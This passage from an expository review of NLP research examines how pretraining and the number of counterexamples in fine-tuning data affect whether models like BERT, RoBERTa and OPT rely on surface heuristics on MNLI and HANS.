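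The multi-task results are similar. BERT's score on all lexical overlap pairs, both easy and misleading, rose from 75.8% to 89.5%, but its score on subsequence pairs rose only from 52.7% to 53.1%. Tu and colleagues found that 85% of MNLI's counterexamples are lexical overlap cases.

### How pretraining changes the number needed

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how the number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the amount of pretraining. They pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the standard RoBERTa, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

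Warstadt and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 20 artificial tasks in which two rules fit the training sentences equally well. In one task, every sentence with label 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contains the word "the", and no sentence with label 0 has either. The test sentences have only one of the two features, so the model's answers show whether it learned the grammatical rule or the surface cue. In some runs, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that fit the grammatical rule but not the surface cue.

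| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples needed before most runs follow the grammatical rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%, if any number is enough |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (standard RoBERTa) | Sometimes none, otherwise about 0.1% |

Most of the models could learn the grammatical features when no surface cue competed with them, and for some features 1 million words of pretraining was enough. Models therefore need much less pretraining to learn a grammatical feature than to rely on it over a surface cue. This fits BERT's behaviour on HANS, where it can probably distinguish subjects from objects but often doesn't use the distinction.

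The amount of pretraining text isn't the only difference between the models, because the standard RoBERTa's text was also more varied and some of the models with less text were smaller. The preference also depends on the cue, since the models rarely relied on sentence length but often relied on whether a sentence was capitalized like a title.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, included a model without a pretrained encoder. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and an LSTM with GloVe vectors on 20 tasks of telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, each with a misleading surface cue. They measured how hard a feature is to learn by its description length,

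$$\text{MDL}=-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{earlier examples}),$$

where $x_i$ is a sentence and $y_i$ says whether it has the feature. (In practice, they retrained the model after each block of examples, not after each one.) A model that learns the feature quickly soon gives the right answers high probability, so the total is small.

Models needed fewer counterexamples when the grammatical feature was easier to learn relative to the surface cue. The rank correlation was –0.82 for BERT and –0.67 for T5. The description lengths of the grammatical features ranged from 93 to 443 bits for BERT and from 946 to 5,872 bits for the LSTM. Even without a competing cue, the LSTM fully learned only 11 of the 20 tasks, while BERT learned all of them.

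This suggests an explanation for Tu and colleagues' finding. Pretraining makes grammatical features easier to pick up, so a few counterexamples are enough to make a model use them. Lovering and colleagues caution that they have shown only a correlation. They also found that an LSTM can learn from very few counterexamples if the right rule is easy. When it had to detect whether a sequence of numbers contained a 1, and the misleading cue was a 2, 0.1% counterexamples was enough. When the rule was that the first and last numbers match, even a large share wasn't enough. So recurrent networks can learn from rare counterexamples, but grammatical rules are hard for them to learn without pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends this work to models fine-tuned by reward instead of labelled examples.

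The percentages from these artificial tasks don't carry over to MNLI. A 1% share of counterexamples was enough for most of Warstadt and colleagues' models, but about 11% of MNLI's full-overlap pairs contradict the shortcut and BERT still fails most of HANS's misleading pairs. The right rule for MNLI is probably much harder to learn than whether a verb ends in "-ing", because whether one sentence follows from another depends on grammar, word meanings and general knowledge together.

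### Adding a few hundred counterexamples

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, added counterexamples to MNLI. Their program swapped the subject and object of sentences such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" to make a second sentence that doesn't follow from the first. With 1,215 of these pairs added, BERT's accuracy on pairs with misleading lexical overlap rose from 28% to 73%, and its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed the same.

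BERT's accuracy on HANS's swapped subjects and objects rose from 53% with 101 added pairs to 100% with 405, a number equal to about 0.1% of MNLI. BERT also improved on constructions that weren't in the added pairs. Its accuracy on misleading pairs with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", rose from 41% to 89%. But it got only 13% of the misleading passives right, so pretraining may not have taught it enough about passives for a few hundred examples of another construction to help.

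These experiments didn't include an LSTM. However, when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates, ESIM did as well as BERT on the misleading pairs. Together with the removal experiment, this suggests that the lead of pretrained models is largest when counterexamples are rare. The lead almost disappears when there are too few counterexamples to learn from, or enough for a model without pretraining to learn from them too. Training on altered reviews similarly reduced BERT's lead over TD-LSTM and GCN in the sentiment tests.

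*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) reports that when counterexamples make up about 1% of the training data or less, a model often switches to a new shortcut instead of the right rule. The 133 negation pairs in MNLI could have that effect.

### Generalising without counterexamples

Tu and colleagues also claim that pretrained models can't extrapolate to patterns absent from the fine-tuning data. Later results contradict this, at least for some tasks and larger models.

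In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) trained models to turn statements into questions. In "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten", the correct rule moves the main verb's "has" to the front, while a shortcut moves the first auxiliary, "hasn't". The training questions fitted both rules, so they included no counterexamples to the shortcut. On sentences where the rules differ, the pretrained transformers T5 and BART moved the right word 87% and 96% of the time. An LSTM and a small transformer, both trained from scratch, did so 11% and 7% of the time.

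This is one of the clearest advantages of pretraining in any of these experiments. But the pretraining text contains many English questions, so T5 and BART had probably seen the correct rule in use, even though the fine-tuning data never required it. Ordinary text contains no such direct examples of the labels in MNLI.

Fine-tuning can also make a model rely more on a shortcut. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) had RoBERTa-large fill a blank between the two sentences of each pair with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Without fine-tuning, it scored 62.6% on HANS. After fine-tuning on 512 MNLI pairs per label, it scored 54.8%, although its accuracy on ordinary pairs rose from 51.1% to 84.3%.

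A random sample of that size should contain only about three of the 727 counterexamples, so the decline fits the explanation. After 20 passes through all of MNLI, RoBERTa-large reached 77.1%. The model seems to learn the shortcut early, and it needs many more examples to unlearn it. Utama and colleagues reduced the decline by penalising changes to the pretrained weights, which raised the HANS score after fine-tuning to 60.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 points.

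The results of Mosbach and colleagues are harder to reconcile with Tu and colleagues' claim. They fine-tuned OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 16 MNLI pairs, which almost certainly included no full counterexample. The smallest models did badly on HANS's lexical overlap pairs, but most runs of the three largest did about as well on them as on ordinary MNLI pairs, or better. They chose the best version of each model by its HANS score, which inflates the results. When they chose by ordinary accuracy, only the largest models still did well. A model also has little chance to learn the shortcut from 16 pairs. On PAWS, most models did no better than always giving the more common answer.

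In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) studied recent language models on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. They compared training data in which a misleading pattern held 10% or 90% of the time. These models also often, but not always, did worse when the pattern was more common.

### Results that need another explanation

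Counterexamples can explain results only on tests that target a shortcut in the training data. They can't account for the losses from typos, because a misspelt word isn't an exception to a shortcut. They also don't explain why BERT handles a replaced word so much better than ESIM. They don't explain much of BERT's lead on reviews with a reversed opinion either, because many of the laptop reviews mention only one aspect and so contain no misleading opinion about another. Knowledge of individual words from pretraining is a more likely reason for both advantages.

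Even on HANS, the number of counterexamples doesn't determine a model's accuracy. The 100 copies of BERT were trained on the same MNLI pairs, yet their accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit the data about equally well. Because MNLI has so few counterexamples, a solution that gets them right fits the data barely better than one that gets them wrong, so which one a model learns can depend on chance.
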